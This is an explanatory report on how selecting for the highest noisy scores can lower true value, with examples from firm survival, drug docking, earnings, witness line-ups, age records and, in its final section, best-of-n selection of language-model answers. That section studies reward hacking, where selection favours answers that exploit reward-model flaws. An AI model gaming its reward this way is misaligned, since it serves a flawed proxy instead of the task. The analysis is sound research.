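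So far, the gains from larger libraries seem to outweigh the losses, at least for one target. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion. The larger library produced more potent molecules, and a higher share of its high-scoring molecules worked. The comparison is uneven because the team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. Chemists also test many high scorers, so a few freak scores affect them much less than they would affect someone who picks only the top scorer.

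### Firms that survive round after round

Selection often happens in rounds, with the weakest performers leaving each time. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that the firms that last longest may not be the most capable.

The researchers simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's skill is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck. In the first version, a firm draws its luck once, on entry, and keeps it. In every period, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them, whose skill is drawn the same way. They ran this simulation 10,000 times for each kind of luck.

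When luck was normal with a standard deviation of 1, the share of high-skill firms kept rising over 100 periods. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended close to the 50% it started from. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be high-skill than firms that had survived 20. Average performance rose throughout, so the industry would have seemed to be steadily improving to anyone who saw only the results.

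Suppose a firm survives only if it performs above a bar that keeps rising. If its luck never changes, surviving many periods is the same as scoring above a cut-off, and the cut-off is higher when there are more periods.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which raising the bar lowers the share of skilled firms. When the bar rises slightly from c, low-skill firms whose luck was just above c drop out, as do high-skill firms whose luck was just above c − 1. The rate at which the surviving firms of each type drop out is therefore the hazard rate of luck, taken at c for low-skill firms and at c − 1 for high-skill firms. If the hazard rate increases with luck, low-skill firms always drop out faster, and the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If the hazard rate eventually decreases, skilled firms eventually drop out faster, and their share falls. If the hazard rate levels off, the share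 of skilled firms levels off too.

The hazard rate increases for uniform, normal and logistic luck. It becomes constant for the double exponential (Laplace) and eventually decreases for the Cauchy, lognormal and Pareto distributions. The first round helps whatever the distribution.

Skilled firms can leave faster than unskilled ones at this stage because the unskilled firms with ordinary luck have already gone. The unskilled firms that remain had enormous luck and are far above the bar. Some of the remaining skilled firms had only moderate luck and survived because of their skill, and the bar is now reaching them.

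Log-concave noise stops m(x) from falling. An increasing hazard rate is a weaker condition, since every log-concave density meets it and so do some others. Denrell and colleagues prove that if the noise meets this weaker condition, average skill above the cut-off keeps rising as the cut-off rises, whatever the distribution of skill. Noise that has an increasing hazard rate but isn't log-concave can therefore make expected true value fall over some range of exact scores without making a stricter cut-off worse.

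A further theorem identifies when selection ends up achieving nothing. Among firms that perform above c, the share with high skill is

1 ÷ [1 + P(N > c)/P(N > c − 1)].

This tends to one half exactly when the ratio of the two probabilities tends to 1. Distributions with this property are called long-tailed, and they include the Cauchy, lognormal and Pareto. So the share of survivors who are skilled returns to its starting value if and only if luck is long-tailed.

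The contaminated normal is not long-tailed, but it can still produce a large temporary fall. Suppose luck is distributed like the noise in the standard example, and a very large group of firms loses its worst 10% each period without replacement. The share of skilled firms among the survivors rises to 87% after about 30 periods, then falls to 53% after about 55, when 0.3% of the firms remain. After that it slowly rises again.

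Denrell and colleagues tested how far the decline depends on their set-up:

- It survived when entrants copied the skill of surviving firms with a probability of 0.7 or 0.9, though not when they always copied.
- It also survived when exit was partly random, provided that poor performers were still much more likely to leave.
- It appeared when skill was normal rather than 0 or 1. They conjecture that it disappears if skill has as long a tail as luck.
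- It never appeared when the bar stayed fixed, since a firm that has once cleared a fixed bar faces no further selection.

Denrell and colleagues suggest that this could explain some puzzling findings. Star employees often perform worse after moving to a new employer, which researchers have blamed on complacency or resentful colleagues. Older firms produce more patents, but other firms cite their newer patents less, which looks like gradual obsolescence. In each case, the original success may have come more from lasting luck than from skill, and that luck doesn't carry over to the new task. Denrell and colleagues say these alternative readings of other people's data need testing against the existing explanations.

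### Measuring again

The decline also disappeared when firms drew new luck in every period, even from the Cauchy distribution. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms then rises in every period for any continuous distribution of luck, because a skilled firm is always less likely to fail the current test than an unskilled one, and luck from earlier periods does not help a firm pass. Later tests have higher cut-offs and may reveal little about skill, but the evidence from the earlier, easier tests remains.

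This suggests that the research team could do better by repeating the promising trials. Suppose it repeats the 46 trials that scored above 2.93, with independent errors, and funds those that score above 2.93 again. About seven pass, and their average quality is 2.36. The seven highest scorers on the first test average 0.27, and even the seven or so whose first scores lie in the best range, around 3.8 to 4.7, average only 1.87. Very few bad trials pass both times, because a trial that went wrong the first time has only a 1% chance of going wrong again.

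A second test can lower the average quality of the funded trials if the bad errors persist, for example because the mistake is in the analysis code or the same clinic recruits the wrong patients again. Suppose that clean noise is new in the second test but every contaminated trial repeats its original error. All of the roughly eight contaminated trials above the cut-off pass again, but only about six of the 38 clean ones do, because the test removes good interventions that were moderately lucky the first time. The average quality of the funded trials is then 1.13, compared with 1.45 if the team had funded all 46 without a retest.

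The share of skilled firms can fall even when performance only partly persists. In another set of simulations, Denrell and colleagues set each period's performance to a fraction b of the previous period's plus a new Cauchy error, and 35% of firms left each period. The share of skilled firms eventually declined when b was 0.9, but rose to a plateau when b was 0.8.

What counts as new noise therefore depends on where the errors come from. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* averages several runs of each candidate on 48 tasks, which reduces the variation between runs. More runs can't show whether a candidate merely suits those 48 tasks, so the paper checks that with 72 other tasks. For the research team, the equivalent check would use a different clinic and a separate analyst rather than reanalyzing the same data.

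Re-scoring the candidates with a different method may not help either. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tried to filter out docking's false positives with programs that predict how a protein and a molecule fold together. It used data from three screens in which chemists had tested 2,340 high-ranking molecules. The programs had reproduced known structures and binding strengths well, but they had trouble re-ranking the docking hits reliably. They might share some of docking's errors, or be too inaccurate to distinguish between molecules that all look promising.

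A second test with fresh, independent noise can still do slight harm if the team uses it badly. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, study screening in stages, where each stage uses only its own new score and the final number of places is fixed. In their example, a health service can treat 5% of people, and risk is uniform between 0 and 1. The first test has an error of up to 0.25 either way, and treating the top 5% on that test gives an average risk of about 0.925 among those treated. If the service instead gives the top 10% a second test, with an error of up to 0.2, and treats the half who score highest on it, the average falls to about 0.922. This happens because the service has to pass more people on the first test so that it can choose among them with the second, and it then ignores their first scores.

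They prove that, for bounded errors, one extra stage makes the outcome worse whenever places are scarce enough and each stage accounts for a meaningful share of the rejections. With many lenient stages, the outcome approaches that of selection without noise. The research team gains from a single retest because its errors are at most 0.25, so the true risk must be high when the score is very high. In the standard example, a very high score usually comes from a large error. A team that ranks its candidates on both scores together avoids even the small loss, since it could always give the second score no weight.

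## Evidence from firms, share prices, witnesses and age records

The research team's trials are invented, so they can show how expected true value could fall as scores rise, but not whether it does in practice. Researchers have proposed similar curves for careers, share prices, witness testimony and recorded ages. In all four, a very high score can be less trustworthy than a moderately high one, though for different reasons.

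| Case | True value | Score | Why a very high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and hit songs | Skill | Success | Early luck brings more luck |
| Share prices | Change in a firm's value | Surprise in its reported earnings | Investors don't know how precise the figure is |
| Police line-ups | Guilt or innocence | Number of witnesses who pick the suspect | The same bias can affect every witness |
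| Age records | True age | Recorded age | A few records are wrong by many years |

Only the age records closely match the contamination model. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

### Success that leads to more success

In the simulations by Denrell and colleagues, long-lived firms could be less skilled than younger ones because each firm kept the luck it drew on entry. In an earlier, 2012 paper, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu instead let luck build up over time. In their model, as described in Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, each simulated player has a level of skill and plays many rounds. Each success or failure makes the same result more likely in the next round. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, there were five million players and 50 rounds. The players with the most successes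 had less skill, on average, than players with somewhat fewer.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Let skill be the chance of winning a round, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.11 (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 10). For 99% of players, the 50 rounds are independent. For the other 1%, the first round's result repeats in all the rest. A player who won 40 rounds then has an expected skill of 0.71. But nearly everyone who won all 50 belongs to the 1%, and their 50 wins are no more informative than one, so their expected skill is only 0.52. If the strength of the effect is instead equally likely to be anything from none to total, the expected skill after 50 wins is still only 0.55.

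This looks like contamination, since the players with perfect records are mostly those whose records are least informative about skill. However, luck in these models arises from earlier results, which depend partly on skill, rather than from an error added to skill. The effect also doesn't have to be rare.

Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that expected skill falls at the highest scores when the strength of reinforcement varies more than skill does, so that some players benefit from it much more than others. If reinforcement is strong but equal for everyone, expected skill in their model dips at middling scores instead. For example, a mediocre academic paper that happens to collect early citations can reach a fairly high total, but only a good paper with early luck reaches the very top.

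To test this, Liu and Tsay repeatedly asked academics to choose the better of two papers. In management, 680 people cast 6,254 votes on a pool of 64 papers. The papers' ratings rose with citations, dipped between about 250 and 400 citations, and then rose again. In psychology, the curve was nearly flat in the middle. Each pool had 64 papers, so the dip can depend on only a few of them, and Liu and Tsay call the surveys exploratory.

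Denrell and Liu's second model replaces reinforcement with random noise. When the noise is large, lucky players of moderate skill outnumber excellent players at the top because moderate skill is much more common. This effect depends on whether an extreme result requires luck or can come from skill alone.

The best evidence of a fall at the top comes from pop music. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit reached, on average, no higher than 40 to 45 with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next one. Nobody observes talent directly, but the next single provides a second measurement of it. This measurement isn't independent of the first, because a hit makes an act famous. But fame should help the next single, so it would tend to hide a fall rather than create one. A record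 company seeking the act with the best prospects would do better to look just below the Top 20.

### Are the highest earners less able?

Wage data provide a much larger sample, with earnings as the score and cognitive ability as the true value. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares Swedish men's wages with their results on a cognitive test they had taken earlier as military conscripts. Fortune (2023) reports that, among the 59,387 men, average ability rose with wages up to about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year and then levelled off. The top 1% of earners did slightly worse on the test than those just below them.

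A very similar data set from Finland shows neither. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used military test scores and earnings from ages 35 to 45, with complete records for 336,000 men. Average ability rose faster near the top. Men in the top 1% of earners scored on average at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. In the top 1%, 29% had the highest grade on the test's nine-point scale. In Sweden, by contrast, the share with the highest grade fell steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

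Terviö could not explain the difference between Finland and Sweden. The Finnish register replaces the highest wages with a single figure, which should weaken the link between ability and earnings near the top, so it can't have produced the steeper rise in Finland. It could hide a fall within the top 1%, but not a plateau across the whole top tenth like the one in the Swedish data. Because the results are opposite in two such similar countries, the Swedish fall is weak evidence that the highest earners are generally less able.

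The bottom of the earnings scale provides a better example of contamination. In both countries, the men with the lowest recorded earnings scored higher on the test than men who earned slightly more. Terviö's educated guess, as he calls it, is that some of these men were not low earners. For example, a man who moved abroad without telling the Finnish authorities appears in the register with an income near zero, however much he earns. Such men vary widely in ability, so their average score is close to that of the whole population, while genuine low earners score below it.

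This reverses the standard example, with the bad errors concentrated at the bottom rather than the top. If the errors are in the earnings, the dip should disappear when men are grouped by test score instead. It does, and average earnings then rise with ability across the whole range.

### Earnings too good to be true

Investors face the same problem as the research team whenever a company reports its earnings. The earnings surprise is the difference between the reported figure and analysts' forecasts. Part of it reflects a real change in the firm's prospects, and part is noise, such as a one-off sale or an accounting choice. In 1996, K. R. Subramanyam modelled investors who don't know how noisy a figure is and have to judge this from the size of the surprise.

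Hautsch, Hess and Müller (2008), in *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision*, set out the mathematics. The precision of a figure is one divided by its variance. Let S be the surprise, ρ the unknown precision of the announced figure, and ρF the precision of investors' beliefs beforehand. After the announcement, investors change their estimate by

S · π(S), where π(S) = E[ρ | S]/ρF.

In this report's notation, ρ/ρF is τ²/(τ² + σ²), the slope of the straight line for noise of a known size. Investors therefore average such slopes, as in Banelli's formula, and the average shrinks as the surprise grows. The rate at which their estimate changes with the surprise is

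π(S) − S² · Var(ρ | S)/ρF.

The estimate always moves in the direction of the surprise, but if the second term exceeds the first, it moves less as the surprise grows. Contaminated normal noise is the special case with two possible precisions. At a score of 5 in the standard example, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 1.43, which gives the slope of −1.13 found earlier. With a wide range of possible precisions and no sharp division between good and bad figures, the second term can be smaller, and the curve may flatten without falling.

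Real share prices respond less steeply to large earnings surprises than to small ones. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2025), in *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, studied more than 176,000 earnings announcements by over 6,000 companies between 1986 and 2019. They measured each surprise as a fraction of the share price and compared it with the share's return over the next five days, relative to the market. For surprises very close to zero, an increase of 0.01 in the surprise went with an extra return of about 17 percentage points. Over a range of surprises 25 times as wide, the same increase went with only 2.4 points. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and much flatter at both ends, but returns don't fall as surprises get larger.

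Graeber and colleagues offer a different explanation for at least part of this shape. News that a company beat or missed its forecast is much easier to understand than what an extra five cents per share is worth. Investors who find a share difficult to value may rely more on whether the company beat or missed and less on the exact number. This would make prices jump at zero and respond weakly elsewhere. As predicted, shares that are harder to value reacted about 13% more strongly to small differences around zero, and about 13% less strongly across the wider window.

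They also ran an experiment in which investors predicted how real share prices would react to an announcement. Half of the investors had to read irrelevant extra information and predict within 40 seconds to qualify for a bonus. Their predictions were more S-shaped than those of the other half. The time limit made the figures harder to process but didn't make them less precise, so Subramanyam's model doesn't explain the difference. It might still explain some of the S-shape that remains when investors have plenty of time.

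Graeber and colleagues also found that share prices responded less to surprises of a size that had rarely occurred before, which fits both explanations. They suggest that investors find unfamiliar numbers harder to interpret. But rare, very large surprises are also the most likely to be noise, so a well-informed investor who had no trouble interpreting numbers should respond weakly to them too.

The employment report, which moves US bond prices more than other economic news, allows a more direct test of uncertain precision. The government later revises its figures, and large past revisions suggest that a new figure is unreliable. Hautsch and colleagues found that the prices of Treasury bond futures had an S-shaped response to surprises in the report, and that the response also depended on how precise the figure seemed from past revisions. Investors therefore considered the figure's reliability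 as well as its size, although they may also have thought in categories.

Trading volume could reveal a fall that prices do not. Suppose one investor expects a firm to earn 6 and another expects it to earn 0, and neither knows how precise the announced figure will be. If the figure is 3, both move towards it and disagree less. If it is 10, the optimist finds it credible and moves to about 9, while the pessimist suspects an error and moves only to about 2. They now disagree more, so they trade. After an even larger surprise, neither believes the figure and trading should decline.

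Data on about 88,000 US earnings announcements between 1990 and 2019 give some support to this prediction. Trading volume rose with the size of the surprise for the smallest 95% of surprises and had no clear relationship with it for the largest 5%. A fitted fourth-degree polynomial has a hump on each side of zero, so it falls as surprises get large, but a curve that can take any shape flattens instead. The data therefore show a flattening, and the fall depends on the choice of a polynomial. The sample also leaves out the most extreme surprises, where a fall should be easiest to see.

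Prices and volume reflect what investors believe about true value, and investors could be wrong about how much a large surprise is worth. To trace m(x) itself, a researcher would have to compare each surprise with the firm's later profits. Graeber and colleagues looked at how prices drifted after the announcements and found signs that investors react too little to large surprises, though these estimates are noisy. If investors do underreact, the true curve is less flat than the one in prices.

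### When every witness makes the same mistake

Unusually strong agreement among witnesses raises suspicion, just as an unusually large number does in all the examples so far. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, asked how confident we should be that a suspect is guilty when several witnesses all pick that person from a police line-up.

The figures for ordinary errors come from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 48% of witnesses failed to pick him. When he was absent, 80% picked someone else. If those witnesses chose at random among the six people in the line-up, about 13% of all witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. Witnesses are therefore about four times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

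Now suppose 1% of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only one who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Gunn and colleagues assume that the bias affects every witness in the case, and that the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before any witness views the line-up. The 90% and the 1% are assumptions rather than measurements.

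The table gives the chance of guilt when all the witnesses pick the suspect. The last column uses the same error rates, but each witness sees a separate line-up with an independent 1% chance of bias.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | 1% of line-ups biased | 0.01% biased | 1% biased, separately for each witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
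| 10 | 58.5% | 97.7% | over 99.99% |
| 13 | 51.9% | 90.0% | over 99.99% |

If 1% of line-ups have a bias that affects every witness, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Further unanimous identifications lower confidence because they suggest that the line-up is biased. Ten witnesses in a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 cases, because each has a 48% chance of missing him. In a biased line-up, all ten would agree about one time in three. Biased line-ups therefore account for most cases of ten unanimous witnesses, even though they are rare.

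Confidence falls because all the witnesses share one error. The last column shows that the rarity of the bias is not enough to cause the fall, since more agreement always means more confidence when each witness's errors are independent. The mechanism therefore differs from that of the standard example, where each trial goes wrong independently. The closest parallel in that example is a retest that repeats the same mistake.

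Gunn and colleagues point out that if a biased line-up is still slightly informative, confidence falls and then rises again instead of returning to 50%. Suppose witnesses in a biased line-up pick a guilty suspect 95% of the time and an innocent one 90% of the time. The chance of guilt then peaks at 94% with three witnesses, drops to 67% with eleven or twelve, and recovers to 94% with fifty. This long recovery resembles the standard example, where expected true value follows a shallow line far beyond the peak.

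In a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the mathematics interesting but suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence. He also noted that the paper has no data on police line-ups. Readers of the post added that witnesses can share a mistake without anyone doing anything wrong. If the culprit and an innocent suspect both have a striking feature, such as blond hair, every witness may pick the suspect because of it. Another reader doubted that real cases ever have enough witnesses for the fall to matter.

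The objection to independence is partly right. The model assumes that witnesses choose independently within a given line-up, whether fair or biased, but real witnesses may talk to each other, see the suspect from the same spot or be misled by the same resemblance. The numbers in the table are therefore unreliable, especially the exact point at which confidence starts to fall. Most of these shared causes, though, make agreement less informative than the model assumes, so they don't justify counting ten witnesses as ten separate pieces of evidence.

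The reader's point about the number of witnesses is harder to answer, because in the 1% case confidence falls only from 94% to 88% as the number rises from three to five, and few investigations have ten. The limit on confidence matters more in practice, and it applies even with three witnesses. If the police might have run the line-up badly, checking how they ran it is better than finding another witness who saw the same line-up.

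Gunn and colleagues also use the model to defend an old rule of Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges could not convict a defendant of a capital crime unanimously. In their model, the chance of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity, so a dissenting judge makes a conviction more trustworthy. A commenter on Gelman's post disputes this reading, saying the passage usually means that courts should stay open to new evidence, not that a unanimous verdict is wrong.

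In an example from computing, the shared failure limits confidence without reducing it. Encryption software often has to check whether a very large number is prime. Each round of a common test, Rabin–Miller, catches a number that isn't prime at least 75% of the time, so the chance that one passes 64 rounds should be at most 1 in 2^128. But a memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, such an error is the more likely cause of a wrong answer, and further rounds barely help. Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk.

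### The oldest people on record

Very old people are so rare that even a few people with wrong birth dates can make up much of the record at the oldest ages. Here the true value is a person's real age, the score is the recorded age, and the noise is zero for almost everyone. The contaminated items are people whose recorded age is wrong by many years, for instance because a clerk miscopied a date or someone took over an older relative's identity.

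To see how large the effect could be, suppose the same number of people reach 80 every year. Their death rate is 6% a year at 80 and doubles every eight years, roughly as death rates do in old age. One person in 10,000 has a recorded age ten years too high.

| Recorded age | Share of records that are wrong | Average true age |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2% | 109.8 |
| 114 | 17% | 112.3 |
| 116 | 47% | 111.3 |
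| 118 | 83% | 109.7 |
| 120 | 97% | 110.3 |

The average true age peaks at a recorded age of about 114 and then falls, so someone recorded as 118 is probably younger than someone recorded as 114. The average starts to rise again before a recorded age of 120, because nearly all the records at that point overstate the true age by the same ten years.

Wrong ages also distort death rates. In this example, the true death rate doubles between ages 110 and 118, from 0.81 to 1.61 deaths per person per year. The rate calculated from the records rises to about 1.03 at 115, then drops to 0.84 at 118, because most people recorded as 118 are really 108 and die at the rate of 108-year-olds. A demographer who trusted the records would conclude that ageing slows or stops.

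Saul Newman made this argument in PLOS Biology in 2018, reporting that age errors at rates below one in 10,000 are enough to produce such a levelling off. Earlier that year, a team of demographers had reported in Science that death rates were essentially constant among 3,836 Italians aged 105 and over. Kenneth Wachter, a member of that team, replied that the age errors in Newman's argument were hypothetical. The team had used documented cases, and errors that could produce a plateau did not necessarily produce this one.

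The disagreement is hard to settle from the ages alone, because the effect of the errors depends on the true death rates. Suppose half of all people over 105 die each year, however old they are. There are then about 1,000 times as many people aged 105 as 115, and the same ratio holds between 110 and 120. If one person in 10,000 has a recorded age ten years too high, about 9% of the records are wrong at each age from 115 up, so average true age keeps rising with recorded age. The records are therefore fairly trustworthy if death rates level off, but the same error rate makes the highest ages almost worthless if death rates keep doubling.

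Newman later found that the number of Americans recorded as reaching 110 fell by 69–82% when states introduced birth certificates. This suggests that most of the earlier records were wrong, although it doesn't establish anyone's true age. Demographers who study long-lived communities such as those in Sardinia have replied that they check ages against civil and church documents, a step that a national count doesn't include.

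## Selecting language-model outputs with an imperfect reward model

True value is easier to measure here than with recorded ages, because a language model can write 10,000 answers to one maths problem and a program can mark them all, so best-of-n selection among such answers is a good way to observe true value rising and falling. The scores come from a reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers, record which answer people prefer, and train a model to give the preferred one a higher score. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

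Gao and colleagues published the best-known curves in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true values and trained smaller models on its preferences. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the large model's score often rose at first and then fell. Other researchers have since seen the same decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block attribute it to selection picking answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Such a curve could come from a few answers with wildly inflated scores, like the botched trials in the standard example, or from errors that are present in every answer and get worse as selection gets stricter.

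### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between selected and unselected answers. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and for best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. So d grows slowly, from 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.6 at n = 2,000. Their formula for the gain in true reward was

R(d) = d · (α − βd),

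where α and β depend on the reward model. Dividing by d gives the gain per unit of d, which falls in a straight line as d rises.

The table compares this line with the standard example. The last column uses Gao and colleagues' formula, with α and β chosen to give the same peak as under contaminated noise, a gain of 1.34 at n = 52.

| n | d | Gain per unit of d, normal noise | Contaminated noise | Gao and colleagues' formula |
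|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 52 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 2.07 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 2.57 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

With normal noise, each unit of d adds nearly the same amount of true reward. Rare contamination barely changes this up to n = 10, because a batch of ten seldom includes a bad item, but the gain collapses at larger n. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain per unit already shrinks between n = 2 and n = 10, which looks more like the effect of steadily growing errors. Their formula also makes the total gain negative once d exceeds twice its value at the peak (at n of about 390,000 in this example). Errors independent of true value can't do that, because the winner's expected true value never drops below the prior mean.

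These curves average over many questions, which weakens the comparison. If the reward model badly mis-scores one answer in ten on some questions and one in a thousand on others, the best n ranges from 10 to 350, and the average could decline smoothly even though each question's curve drops sharply. We need to look at individual questions to tell the explanations apart.

### Correct and incorrect answers as two score distributions

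*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models best-of-n sampling for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. True value is 1 or 0, and its prior mean is the share p of answers that are correct. The scores of correct and incorrect answers have separate distributions. Best-of-n picks a correct answer if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one.

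Suppose both distributions are normal, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw (c for correct, w for wrong). Going from one answer to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random incorrect one, which here means μc > μw. For very large n the means hardly matter, because the highest scores come from whichever distribution is wider. This gives four cases:

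| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0 |

If the reward model's errors were independent of correctness, scores for correct and incorrect answers would have the same spread, and accuracy would rise slowly towards 100% whenever correct answers scored higher on average. With a perfect checker, the failure rate shrinks exponentially as the number of answers n grows. With a reward model whose mean scores for correct and incorrect answers are one standard deviation apart, Yano and colleagues' formula for normal scores implies that going from 100 answers to 10,000 divides the failure rate by only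 about four.

The rise and fall in the second row therefore requires errors that depend on the answer. Wrong answers plausibly vary more in score than right ones, because they can range from gibberish to nearly right.

Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score a public collection of answers, with 10,000 answers per problem and 2,878 combinations of a maths or programming problem and a language model. Averaged over each data set, correct answers always scored higher than incorrect ones, and the scores of incorrect answers usually varied more. On individual problems, both conditions for an eventual decline held in 71% of cases.

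For example, a reward model called RAMO scored answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Correct answers averaged −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones averaged −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. Treat these averages as if they described a single problem where half the answers are correct. The expected-value curve m(x) is then the probability that an answer scoring x is correct. It is 28% at a score of −4 and 61% at −1, but only 15% at 0 and 0.5% at 1. In between, it peaks at 79%, at a score of

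x = (μc·σw² − μw·σc²)/(σw² − σc²) = −2.15.

Unlike with the contaminated normal, the position of this peak doesn't depend on p, because changing p multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor at every score. The curve also never rises again after the peak, as it does with the contaminated normal. Far beyond the peak, a score from a contaminated trial still gives a little information about quality, but here a very high score is nearly conclusive evidence that the answer is wrong.

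### How many answers to draw

The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ·√(2 ln m). Yano and colleagues use this approximation to estimate when incorrect answers catch up. Setting the two highest scores equal, with m = n for both groups, gives

n* = exp[(μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)].

In the RAMO example, the means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.483, so n* is about 22.

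This formula leaves out the mixture weight p, although only about np of the n answers are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect. Including p would change √(2 ln n) to √(2 ln n + 2 ln p) for the correct answers. The difference between these square roots shrinks to zero as n grows, because ln p stays fixed while ln n increases without limit. Leaving p out is therefore justified when n* is huge, but at n = 22, ln n is only 3.1, and for p = 0.1, ln p is −2.3. With p = 0.5, including the weight doubles n* to 44. With p = 0.1, the corrected equation has no solution, because by this approximation the best incorrect answer outscores the best correct one at every n. Yano and colleagues also give the corrected equation, but found that it changed accuracy very little in their experiments.

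The exact accuracies show why the correction matters less than it seems:

| n | Accuracy if half the answers are correct | Accuracy if a tenth are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 75% | 24% |
| 16 | 73% | 24% |
| 32 | 69% | 22% |
| 64 | 63% | 18% |
| 256 | 48% | 10% |

The best n is about 7 or 8 when half the answers are correct and about 12 when a tenth are, so the share of correct answers has only a modest effect on it. When half are correct, using n = 22 gives an accuracy of 71%, about four points below the best.

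The formula comes fairly close partly because two errors offset each other. It estimates the n at which the highest correct and incorrect scores tie, which is well past the n at which accuracy peaks. But √(2 ln m) overstates the highest of a few draws, so the formula places the tie too early. With half the answers correct, the real tie is at about n = 210. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale, not the exact optimum, though the two agreed well in their simulations.

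The formula is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. When another reward model scored Pythia-12B's answers to harder maths problems, the scores had a variance of 2.3 for correct answers and 2.5 for incorrect ones. Even allowing for rounding, n* is above 10^40. This case meets the condition for a decline, but no practical n would show it. The 71% of cases that meet the condition may therefore include few where a decline occurs at any practical n.

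### Stopping early

In deployment, nobody knows which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treat the component with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other component is wider, they calculate n* and stop sampling once the number of answers reaches it, with a minimum of 32. They then return the highest-scoring answer.

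The table shows results for four reward models with a budget of 8,192 answers per problem. Declining problems are those where Yano and colleagues found that selection eventually did harm.

| Reward model | All problems: full budget | All problems: early stopping | Declining problems: full budget | Declining problems: early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
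| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule generates a fifth to a third fewer answers with almost no loss in overall accuracy, but it avoids only part of the decline. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the declining problems was 15.8% at n = 32, so early stopping recovered about a third of the accuracy lost at the full budget. Stopping every problem at 32 would have avoided the loss, but overall accuracy would have been 32.6% instead of 37.3%.

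The data don't show exactly how steep the decline is. With the same Skywork model, accuracy on the declining problems was 15.8% at n = 512, 10.3% at n = 4,096 and 3.7% at n = 8,192. Rare large errors would produce a late, sudden drop like this, but the sampling method could also contribute. Every draw came from a fixed pool of 10,000 answers, so at n = 8,192 the pool's top-scoring answer wins more than half the time. On any problem where that answer is wrong, accuracy must fall towards zero as n approaches the size of the pool. Fresh answers to the same problems would show how much of the drop comes from the pool.

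The rule can also misidentify its two components. In 11% of cases, incorrect answers had the higher average score, so labelling the components by their means gets them backwards. Yano and colleagues calculate that this could cause harmful stopping in only 1.4% of cases, where the correct answers' scores are also more spread out and accuracy would recover at large n. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 lowers that to 0.4%. The wide component may also consist of inaccurately scored answers, both correct and incorrect, as in the contaminated normal. A fit to scores alone can't distinguish that from a wide group of incorrect answers.

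### Does the curve turn only once?

Finding the best n is easier if true reward has only one peak. The theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* would guarantee this for any bounded true reward, since under it true reward changes direction at most once as selection intensifies.

As worded, the theorem is false. Let u be an answer's percentile on the reward model's score, from 0 to 1, and suppose that answers at percentile u have an average true reward of

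r(u) = u − 2u² + 1.15u³.

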